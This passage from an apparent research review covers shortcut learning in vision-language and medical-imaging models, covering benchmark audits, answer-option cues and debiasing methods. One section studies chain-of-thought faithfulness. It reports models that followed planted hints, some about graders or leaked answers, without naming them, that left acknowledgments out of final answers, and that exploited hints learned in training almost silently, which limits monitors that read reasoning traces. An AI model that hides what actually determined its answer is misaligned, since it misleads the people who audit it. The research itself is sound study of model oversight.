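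The choice of rule also affects estimates of how many questions need the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models' answers to classify the questions in MMStar. Under a strict all-or-none rule, 22.5% of the questions depended on the image. The share rose to 54.8% under a looser rule, which required at least two models to be right with the image and no more than one without it. For the yes-or-no questions in HallusionBench, the two figures were 14.7% and 50.3%. Such percentages mean little unless the rule is stated with them. The same caution applies to Ahmed and colleagues' finding that at least one of five models could answer 46.1% of their questions without the image, since each additional model adds more lucky guesses.

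### What the answer options give away

Deleting a question that a model can answer without the image doesn't show why the model could answer it. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons by withholding different parts of the input from several open models, in 13 configurations. It used 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical benchmarks, including MedXpertQA-MM and the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz.

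| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Guessing would give about 22% accuracy. The models kept 79% of their accuracy above that level without the image, and 19% when given only the answer options. The 79% partly reflects legitimate evidence, since many of these questions include a patient's history. The 19% is harder to justify, because a list of possible diagnoses contains no information about the patient.

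Wang and colleagues got much more from the options by fine-tuning a small language model to answer from them, along with statistics about their wording and the name of the dataset. The model scored 38.12% overall, and 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, where guessing would give 20%. One reason is that the correct option is longer than all the others in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's questions. People who write exam questions often add detail to the correct option to make it strictly true.

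To test whether ordinary models use such cues, the researchers edited the answer options and compared the models' answers before and after. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, which had to leave the correct answer and the medical content intact. The researchers tested 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

| Cue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest or most specific | 306 | −6.58 points |
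| Only the correct option states a location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

An edit could lower accuracy by making the question harder, but further tests make this less likely for the length edits. The repair lengthened one or two wrong options, and the models then chose those options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. In a reverse test that shortened the correct option, models shown only the options chose it 6.79 points less often. In 21 pairs where the text was identical before and after, the change was close to zero. The new wording may still have made some wrong options more convincing for reasons other than length. Medical experts who reviewed a sample of 150 edited questions had minor concerns about eight and judged none invalid.

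These cues account for only a little of the overall score. In 1,664 of the questions, the correct option was longer than all the others. If removing that cue lowered accuracy on all of these questions by 6.58 points, average accuracy on the whole collection would fall by 1.4 points. The effect varied by model. It was 10.7 points for one small Qwen model but only 1.8 for GPT-5.4, a loss that could be due to chance. Most of the accuracy without images must therefore come from the content of the questions and options rather than from these stylistic cues.

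### Arrows and patients' backgrounds

Wang and colleagues made similar edits to the images, erasing arrows, circles and other added marks that pointed to the relevant finding. They kept 200 pairs in which the edit had left the medical content intact. Average scores fell by 1.82 points for the Qwen3.5 models, 1.18 for the GPT models and 0.83 for Qwen3-VL, while the two MedGemma models improved slightly. Individual models varied more than these averages, with GPT-5.4-mini losing 3.55 points and GPT-5.4 almost none. Models often mentioned the marks in their answers even when removing them made little difference.

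In another 302 questions, the researchers removed or neutralised patient details that weren't needed for the answer, such as ethnicity, occupation, housing or drug use. The average changes were again small, from −1.29 points for the Qwen3.5 models to +0.26 for MedGemma. These averages don't rule out harm in particular cases, and the researchers warn against treating this as a test of demographic bias.

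Some rare cues revealed the answer more directly. Writing inside the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65 questions, and a visible device or surgical material did so in nine. The researchers could safely edit the writing out of only 15 images. They recommend dropping confirmed device cases because erasing an implant would change the image's medical content.

### A cleaned benchmark with scores below chance

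Wang and colleagues assembled a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from three of the six benchmarks. They chose hard questions that seemed to need the image, and repaired or removed those with known shortcuts. Accuracy fell to 5.21% without the image and to 12.33% with only the options.

Both figures are too low to come from removing shortcuts alone. Guessing would give 20% on two of the source benchmarks and about 26% on the third, so a model that learned nothing from the text should get at least a fifth of the questions right. Scores far below that suggest the selection favoured questions on which the text leads these models, or similar ones, to a wrong answer. As with B-Clean, a new model that responds to the text differently could score higher from the text alone without having found a new shortcut.

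With the complete input, the models averaged 26.59%, little better than guessing. Without the question stem, they did slightly better, at 28.47%. Three medical experts reviewed 70 wrong answers and attributed 36 to the model's reading of the image or its reasoning, and 29 to problems with the question or the data. Choosing questions that models get wrong evidently collects faulty questions as well as difficult ones. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free". Like Asadi and colleagues, they stress that their results don't imply that models never use images.

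### Video, sound and the newest models

Omni-modal models also keep part of their accuracy when they receive only text. In *Modality Fault Lines*, 14 models scored between 34.2% and 47.8% on text alone, on average 16 points above chance, compared with 64.2% to 84.2% on the complete input. The models with the highest scores on the complete input did not score highest on text alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the complete input (84.2%) and scored 40.8% on text alone, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 68.4% and 47.8%. With only the question and the answer options, the models averaged about 32%, so more than half of their text-only margin over chance came from other text that accompanied the recordings.

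More recent benchmarks are harder for the newest models to answer without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked 960 questions with and without the image. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with it and 54.3% without, and the older Qwen2.5-7B did almost exactly the same. Across all the models, accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the image but only from 49% to 60% without it, so differences between models on this benchmark must come mainly from how they use the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* also built a benchmark that depends strongly on images. Removing the image from its basic questions lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points.

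*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks about images and video with the media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four every time. With random guesses on yes-or-no questions, about one in seven of the tasks passed at least once would be passed all three times, or about ten of the 67. The results therefore show no sign of a group of tasks that the model could reliably solve from the text. One question asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director without standing up. The model correctly answered no, explaining that the director was too far away.

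A benchmark can be designed to prevent models from scoring above chance without the image. *Beyond Correct Answers* pairs each question with two images that have opposite answers. Without the images, the two requests are identical, so a model that answers consistently gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%. Any score above that has to come from the images, so nobody needs to delete questions that a particular model happened to guess. Compared with this baseline, the images added 30 to 36 points for GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen models. They added 3.7 points for LLaVA, which could be due to chance.

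## Whether written reasoning reveals the cue that was used

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before or with their answer. This *reasoning trace* is *faithful* if it identifies what actually determined the answer. If traces were reliably faithful, an auditor could read them and skip most of the swapping, masking and editing described above.

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what changed the answer, so they plant the cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor prefers B. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option and count how many of those traces mention the hint:

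faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

### Naming a cue and resisting it

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, ran this kind of test with images on small current models from three companies. A text hint and marks on the image both pointed to the same wrong answer, but the image still contained the evidence for the right answer. The table covers only questions the model answered correctly without the cues. "Named" includes traces that mention a cue in order to reject it.

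| Model and task | Followed, named | Followed, silent | Resisted, named | Resisted, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, style and similarity | 0 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6-Luna, polygon colours | 6 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Luna, recoloured photographs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, style and similarity | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, polygon colours | 13 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recoloured photographs | 2 | 0 | 38 | 9 |
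| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, polygon colours | 20 | 0 | 17 | 5 |

On the style and similarity questions, GPT-6-Luna followed the cues 19 times out of 22 and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 named a cue for 40 of the 49 photographs but followed it for only two of those 40. Whether a model mentions a cue therefore doesn't show whether it used the cue. The counts are too small and the procedures too different to rank the models.

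The researchers studied an older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more closely on 50 polygon scenes. With the image marks alone, it followed the cue in 44 scenes, 40 of them silently. With the text hint added, it followed the cues in 49 scenes but was silent in only six. Someone who tracked only silent errors would have concluded that the model had improved. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had traces that mentioned only the text hint, and eight had traces that mentioned the image marks. When a trace left out the marks, the model may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them without mentioning them.

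Asking the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, the request removed the six remaining silent errors, but the model still followed the cues 39 times. On 65 photographs, the share of answers that followed the cues rose from 83% to 95%. An AI judge labelled the traces in all these tests, and its labels matched the final human labels on 112 of 113 sampled judgments.

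### Hints placed in metadata

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions without images. One hint put the wrong answer in metadata tags attached to the question, much like the false record fields in Chiu and colleagues' experiment. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers, and Young measured in two ways whether the models acknowledged the hints.

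| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
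| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint had the highest faithfulness rate by keyword search, which accepted any mention of the hint, but the second lowest when Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on it. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the paper states what counted as an acknowledgment.

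Some answers also switch by chance, and in those cases a trace that doesn't attribute the switch to the hint is accurate. A sixth manipulation, which only moved the target option to first place, produced 186 switches. If chance produced that many with every hint, it would account for 29% of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint but 6% of the 3,232 after the unauthorised one. Chance switches could therefore explain part of the gap between those two rows.

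With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size hardly predicted them. Young took the six types of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which he reports found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser criterion and possible updates to the model, so the higher figures aren't evidence that traces have become more faithful since 2025.

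Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. These models acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time. This setup is closer to medical imaging, where models learn most shortcuts in training and the prompt doesn't state them. A model may also be unable to describe a scanner's noise pattern, though it can easily quote a professor's opinion. Hint experiments therefore probably overstate how often a trace would reveal a learned shortcut.

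Whether an auditor sees an acknowledgment also depends on which text they can read. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the answer will usually miss the acknowledgment.

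### Cues in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared text cues with image cues. They used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and another in which it favoured the wrong one. When the cue changed a model's answer, GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning trace as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out.

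Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning named cues much more often than the other models, whose rate was effectively zero. But even the reasoning models named image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box's lines or the objects' positions. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Unlike line thickness, a hint is a plausible reason for an answer.

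Two datasets with natural correlations fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, all the models acknowledged at significant rates that they had used the background. On CelebA, where blond hair is more common among women, no model stated that it had used gender to judge hair colour, although many traces mentioned gender. The researchers have no tested theory of why the results differ, and they saw some commercial models' reasoning only through summaries or prompted explanations.

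In some traces, the model reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly chose the other one. This happened more often when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so a reader could treat such a reversal as a reason to investigate, even if the model doesn't name the cue. Reversals were less common with image cues, which models also rarely name.

Other studies report similar gaps between models' written reasoning and the cues they used. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models on pictures with one object removed at a time. The written reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal changed the prediction a lot and mentioned one whose removal changed it little. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes an earlier study that added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box to chest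 X-ray questions. The text cues changed the models' explanations more than the image cues did.

An auditor can learn more from a trace that doesn't mention a cue if the model usually names the cue when it uses it. Suppose a model uses a cue in half of its answers and never falsely claims to have used it. If it names the cue in 70% of the answers that use it, as with Young's metadata hints, a trace that omits the cue lowers the probability that the model used it from 50% to 0.15/0.65 = 23%. Qwen2.5-VL named the image marks in only four (9%) of the 44 scenes where it followed them without a text hint. At that rate, an omission lowers the probability only to 0.455/0.955 = 48%.

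An explicit statement that the model relied on a cue is much more informative than a passing mention, because such a statement is unlikely to be false. A passing mention is still useful to an auditor who didn't know the cue was in the data, because the auditor can then test the model with that cue removed or swapped.

### Readers who don't know about the hint

In most of these experiments, the judge knows which cue to look for. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They used maths problems that appeared entirely inside an image, so the only relevant text in the prompt was a misleading hint. They sampled ten answers per problem with the hint and ten without, and measured its effect as

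total effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint),

which allows for answers that would have matched the hint by chance.

A second model then read the traces. In one test, it was told there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it judged only whether the answer came mainly from text or from the image.

Which reader did better depended on how the answering model had been trained. Models without reasoning training seldom mentioned the hint, but their short traces often contradicted the image, so the uninformed reader did better. For reasoning-trained models, the informed reader did better because it could look for mentions of the hint, while the uninformed reader often mistook their long, fluent traces for genuine reasoning about the image. A stronger reader, GPT-5.4-mini, got similar scores in a partial check. An auditor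 looking for unknown shortcuts is in the uninformed reader's position and usually has traces from reasoning-trained models.

Placing the hint inside the image usually made little difference to its effect or to how easily the reader could detect it. But one subtle hint, a line of debugging output containing an answer, reliably influenced most models only when it appeared in the image.

A trace may also reveal little because the model settled on its answer early. Across 18 models, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that the final answer was often the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Later steps more often reinforced the early answer than corrected it, although reasoning-trained models corrected more of their mistakes.

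Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested how much the written steps matter by replacing them. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and varied the text it continued from. The model was right three times when it continued from its original reasoning about the cued image, and 30 times when it continued from its reasoning about the version without cues. It was right 38 times when given only the answer from the version without cues, and once when given the reasoning from that version with the answer removed. The benefit of the better reasoning could therefore have come largely from the answer it contained. However, the reasoning with the answer removed was mostly generic, so the test doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning would be useless.

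### Traces written without an image

In mirage mode, the model is given no image and isn't told that it's missing, so its reasoning trace can't be an accurate account of looking at one. Asadi and colleagues observed that models in this mode often described an image that would justify their answer, without mentioning the clues in the question that might have led to it. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones written with a real image.

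A text-only "super-guesser" for chest X-ray questions wrote explanations comparable to those of the leading multimodal models, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. The model can't process images, so every finding it described came from patterns in text.

*CheXthought* (2026) reports a similar result from a simpler request, which asked models to interpret a chest X-ray and reason step by step with no X-ray attached. Every model described signs of disease every time.

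These results show that a detailed visual description is weak evidence that the model used the image, though descriptions written with an image may still be accurate. Asadi and colleagues observed the similarity in examples. A test in which readers sorted the two kinds of trace without knowing their origin would be stronger evidence. A radiologist can expose an invented finding by checking the X-ray, but confirming that a finding is there doesn't establish that the model detected it.

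### Mentions and harmful use in MedQA-MM

In the MedQA-MM study, Wang and colleagues erased arrows and circles from medical images or neutralised unnecessary details about patients. They also had GPT-5.4 read the models' explanations for the original questions and judge whether each one mentioned or relied on the cue that the edit removed.

Because a mention need not affect the answer, they defined a stricter measure called *bad-use*. It counts a run only if the explanation used the cue, the original answer was right, and the answer after the edit was wrong. The bad/cue ratio divides these runs by all the runs whose explanation used the cue. For the arrows and other marks, the results were:

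| Model family | Explanations that used the cue | Bad/cue ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma | 41.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.6% | 4.6% |

MedGemma and Qwen3.5 mentioned the marks about equally often, but Qwen3.5's ratio was nearly three times as high. For the patient details, MedGemma's explanations used the cue 73.5% of the time, but its ratio was only 5.8%. Counting mentions alone would have made MedGemma look like the model family most dependent on the cue in both tests.

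Answers can vary from run to run, so the stricter measure will count some that change from right to wrong by chance. Removing the marks lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 0.05 points, yet 5.6% of its explanations that used a mark counted as harmful. Changes from wrong to right must have offset nearly all the losses, but the measure ignores them. It also leaves out runs in which a model followed an arrow without mentioning it. The change in accuracy includes those runs, so it is the better measure of how much a model depends on the marks overall.

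### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activations might reveal whether it used the image even if the text of its trace doesn't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, as the models answered questions that came with an image. Each probe predicted whether the model would have given much the same response without the image.

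To label the responses, the researchers ran every question with and without its image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the two answers matched and their wording was similar (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty because the image was missing. They discarded most other cases as ambiguous.

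A probe could succeed on such data just by recognising the topic. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for sets in which some wordings led to a mirage-like response and others didn't. Each pair of training examples then had the same image and nearly the same question, but opposite labels.

With these pairs, linear probes on the models' main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the response scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but sometimes by only one to three points. Probes on individual attention components reached 81%, but the researchers picked the component with the best test score, which inflates the result. Some datasets were also tiny, with only 18 paired examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

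Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and was right 71% to 97% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the probe's input includes information from the same image-free run that determined the label.

Nobody yet knows whether a probe trained on one benchmark would work on another. Ben-Levi and colleagues report transfer results only for the word-based classifier, which mostly performed close to chance on a new benchmark.

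The label is also a weak proxy for whether the model ignored the image. If the question suggests pneumonia and the X-ray clearly shows it, a model that examines the X-ray carefully can still be labeled "mirage-like" because it may give the same answer without the X-ray. The opposite label depends on whether the model noticed that the image was missing, so a probe may partly detect wordings that make the model cautious. The researchers acknowledge that the label is a heuristic and that their evidence is correlational.

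The researchers hypothesize that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model ignores the image and answers from the text, and other times it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text slightly lowered Ovis's confidence in the right answer on average, so text alone seems a poor explanation for its mirages. But sorting the other benchmarks' questions by whether a person would need the image didn't make the probes more accurate.

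For now, the most accurate of these probes needs a second run without the image. An auditor who has both runs can compare the answers directly instead of using the probe.

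## Removing a cue or the model's reliance on it

Once tests show that a model relies on a cue, developers can change the training data, the training method or how they use the finished model.

### Balancing and cleaning the data

The most direct remedy is to break the link between cue and answer in the training data. In the two-site example, if each of the 50 healthy patients at site A and the 50 sick patients at site B counts nine times as much in training, the site no longer predicts the disease. The best predictor then uses only the sign of disease. Its accuracy stays at 80% if the link between site and disease changes, but at the original hospitals this is lower than the 90% achieved by following the scanner.

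Such reweighting makes the model depend heavily on a few patients. Everything it learns about sick people at site B comes from 50 cases, which a large network could memorise. Removing patients until every group has 50 avoids the uneven weights but discards 80% of the data. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on UrbanCars, a set of composite images used to train models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Both mismatch in only 0.25%, so equalising the groups left very little data. Accuracy on images with the original mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

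Collecting both classes on every device is better than repeating existing patients, because new patients add information. Adding clean data may not be enough. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, stamped chest X-rays with symbols that usually matched the diagnoses, trained a classifier on them, and then trained it further on X-rays without symbols. Its AUC on unmarked X-rays was 0.814. When only the patients without the disease had the symbol, the AUC was 0.012, which means the classifier rated nearly all of them more likely to have the disease than the patients who did. None of the clean X-rays paired a symbol with the wrong diagnosis, so they gave the classifier no evidence against relying on the symbols.

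A model pretrained to match X-rays with their reports scored 0.648 on the same test, perhaps because the reports don't mention the symbols. Training on text doesn't always help, though, since caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to camera traces.

Cropping out or painting over a mark works if developers know where it is and nothing else in the image carries the same information. It worked for surgical ink. But Bender and colleagues found that photoacoustic devices could still be identified with an AUC of 1.0 after a series of image corrections. Repaired exam questions can also still contain other cues.

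### Changing the training

Several methods refine reweighting. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) focuses training on the group where the model currently performs worst. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on balanced data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared these methods on bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark. On the worst combination of bird and cues, ordinary training reached 66.5% accuracy and these methods reached 83% to 90%.

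Another option is to drop one input at random during training. This protects against a missing input better than against a misleading one. Hiding the clinical note, for example, restores the image encoder's training signal, so the model learns to answer from the image when the note is missing, but it doesn't learn to rely less on a note that is present. In the two-site example, a model trained this way would use the sign whenever the scanner is hidden but still follow the scanner whenever it is available.

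*Augmentation* alters training images at random so that traces left by the camera or by image processing no longer help the model. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on a network trained on ImageNet with some alterations already included by default. Removing any of these usually made the network more sensitive to both kinds of trace. Adding blur reduced its sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Adding colour jitter, blur and conversion to grey together greatly reduced its sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. These alterations suit photographs of everyday objects, but blurring a radiograph could also erase a thin fracture line.

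### An adversarial layer for a finished encoder

Augmentation requires training the encoder again. Stojnić and colleagues also propose a correction for an encoder that already exists. They leave the encoder unchanged and add a linear layer *f*, which converts each feature vector *x* into a new one of the same length. A classifier *h* tries to identify the image's JPEG settings from *f(x)*. The layer starts by changing nothing, and training then alternates between two steps:

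1. Keep *f* fixed and train *h* to identify the JPEG settings.
2. Keep *h* fixed and train *f* to make *h* fail.

Each step lasts ten passes through the data, and the pair is repeated ten times. Repetition matters because a layer that defeats one classifier may leave the trace in a form that a newly trained classifier can find. In the second step, the layer minimises

L = α × L(keep) + β × L(separate) + γ × L(confuse).

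With σ as the logistic function and τ as a constant that sets the scale, the three terms are:

- L(keep) is the average of −log σ(f(x)·x / τ). It is small if the new features still point in the same direction as the old ones, which preserves the image's content.
- L(separate) averages −log(1 − σ(f(x)·f(y) / τ)) over pairs of different images *x* and *y* with the same JPEG settings. It pushes such images apart, so that shared compression no longer makes them look alike.
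- L(confuse) measures how far *h*'s predictions are from giving every JPEG setting the same probability.

The second and third terms both helped reduce sensitivity. The first made little difference with a linear layer but was crucial with a more flexible network, which could destroy the content without it.

The table shows both remedies on the ImageNet network. Distraction is the earlier measure of how much a trace interferes with recognising the subject.

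| Remedy | Accuracy | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera type | JPEG settings identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 37.3% |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 30.7% |
| Adversarial layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 31.2% |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 24.7% |

The layer was trained only on JPEG labels, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and camera type. With both remedies, the model nearly stopped relying on the JPEG trace, although a classifier could still identify the JPEG settings more often than the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

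The layer often improved accuracy on altered test images, such as sketches of the same objects. The gains were largest for the encoders most sensitive to traces, but the layer sometimes lowered the accuracy of less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

### Separating disease features from the cue

Other methods build the separation into training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several. Most divide an encoder's features into a part *z₁* that predicts the disease and a part *z₂* that predicts the cue, and minimise

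classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The benchmark used three versions of *D*: distance correlation, mutual information (estimated by an extra network called MINE) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It also included adversarial training, which uses one set of features and rewards the encoder when a cue classifier fails, and rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups.

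The three tasks were to classify handwritten digits as low or high, with stroke thickness as the cue; to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue; and to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the cue. The cue matched the answer in 95% of training images (a phi of 0.9). The AUCs below come from tests in which the cue matched the answer in only 5% of images.

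| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, X-rays | AUC, eye scans | Sex identified from the X-ray disease features | Training time in minutes (digits / X-rays / eye scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 10 / 19 / 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 6 / 14 / 11 |
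| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 / 3 / 10 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 501 / 52 / 76 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 11 / 5 / 9 |

MINE and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing performed best, but MINE took far longer to train. Müller and Berens recommend the combination over rebalancing alone. The combination had a clearly higher AUC than rebalancing alone only on the eye scans, where the cue was artificial. On the X-rays the difference was 0.01, well within the variation between training runs, although the combination removed more information about the patient's sex.

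MMD may have performed poorly because it compares the overall distributions of *z₁* and *z₂*. Two copies of the same features have the same distribution, so MMD can be zero even when *z₁* and *z₂* depend on each other completely.

The best methods did not reduce accuracy on the original test sets, and on the X-rays they raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88. But none of the tests kept the strong link between cue and answer found in training, and a shortcut helps most when that link holds. The benefit also depended on the strength of the link. On the digits, no method helped much unless the cue matched the answer in more than 85% of training images (a phi of 0.7), although some methods helped on the X-rays at weaker links. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about links as weak as those an audit typically finds.

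In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort brain scans into younger and older people. Two cues, sex and the study the scan came from, each matched the answer in 90% of training images. MIMM-X separates the age features from both cues at once, using the same estimator as MINE. They tested the networks with the original link between the cues and the answer still in place.

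| Method | Accuracy, links as in training | Accuracy, no links | Accuracy, links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Separation from one cue at a time | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

MIMM-X was the most stable, but it lost 12 points of accuracy where the links still held. Rebalancing was more accurate on two of the three tests, but it required a training set more than three times as large. MIMM-X also depended on a step that adjusts the weight of each prediction task. Without that step, its accuracy with reversed links fell to 33.2%.

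### Does removing one cue strengthen another?

Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one cue often increases its reliance on another. On UrbanCars, an ordinary network lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11 when only the object was. Balancing the data by object alone removed the loss from misleading objects but increased the loss from misleading backgrounds to 60 points. Balancing by background alone increased the loss from misleading objects to 36 points. On ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, augmentation that changed the images' texture reduced reliance on texture but increased the effect of a watermark on the carton class.

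Stojnić and colleagues state that their result contradicts this, because suppressing JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Alavi's analysis helps explain the difference. In a simple linear model, the real evidence and each cue add a fixed amount to a total if they point to the right answer and subtract it if they don't. The model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the real evidence is the car, with an amount of 2, and the cues are the background, with 3, and the object, with 2.

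| Cues the model no longer uses | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 |
| Object | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Object and background | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the object makes the model wrong whenever the background misleads it, although it relies on the background no more than before. Previously, the model got some of these cases right because the object happened to point to the correct answer and outweighed the background. The worst case, in which both cues mislead, improves from −3 to −1. Li and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Every method that used labels for only one cue reduced the loss when both cues misled but increased the loss from the other cue alone.

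Alavi found the same pattern in the bird photographs. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst combination.

The two findings are compatible. Background and object are separate features, so removing one leaves the other untouched. JPEG compression, resizing and camera type all leave faint low-level patterns. A network may detect these patterns with some of the same features, so one correction can weaken them all. Stojnić and colleagues did not test whether their layer changed reliance on visible cues such as backgrounds. Until someone does, developers who remove one cue should test the others again, including combinations in which several cues are misleading at once.

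### The need for labels

Most of these methods require labels for which examples contain the cue. Researchers can create these labels for the JPEG layer by compressing any image themselves, but they can't retake an old X-ray on another scanner. Alavi cites a proof that training data alone can't identify a shortcut in general, because two different causal explanations can produce the same data.

Some methods guess the labels from a model's mistakes early in training. Li and colleagues found that their network relied mainly on the background after one pass through the data, but relied on the object just as much after two. Guessing after one pass increased the loss from misleading objects, and guessing after two increased the loss from misleading backgrounds.

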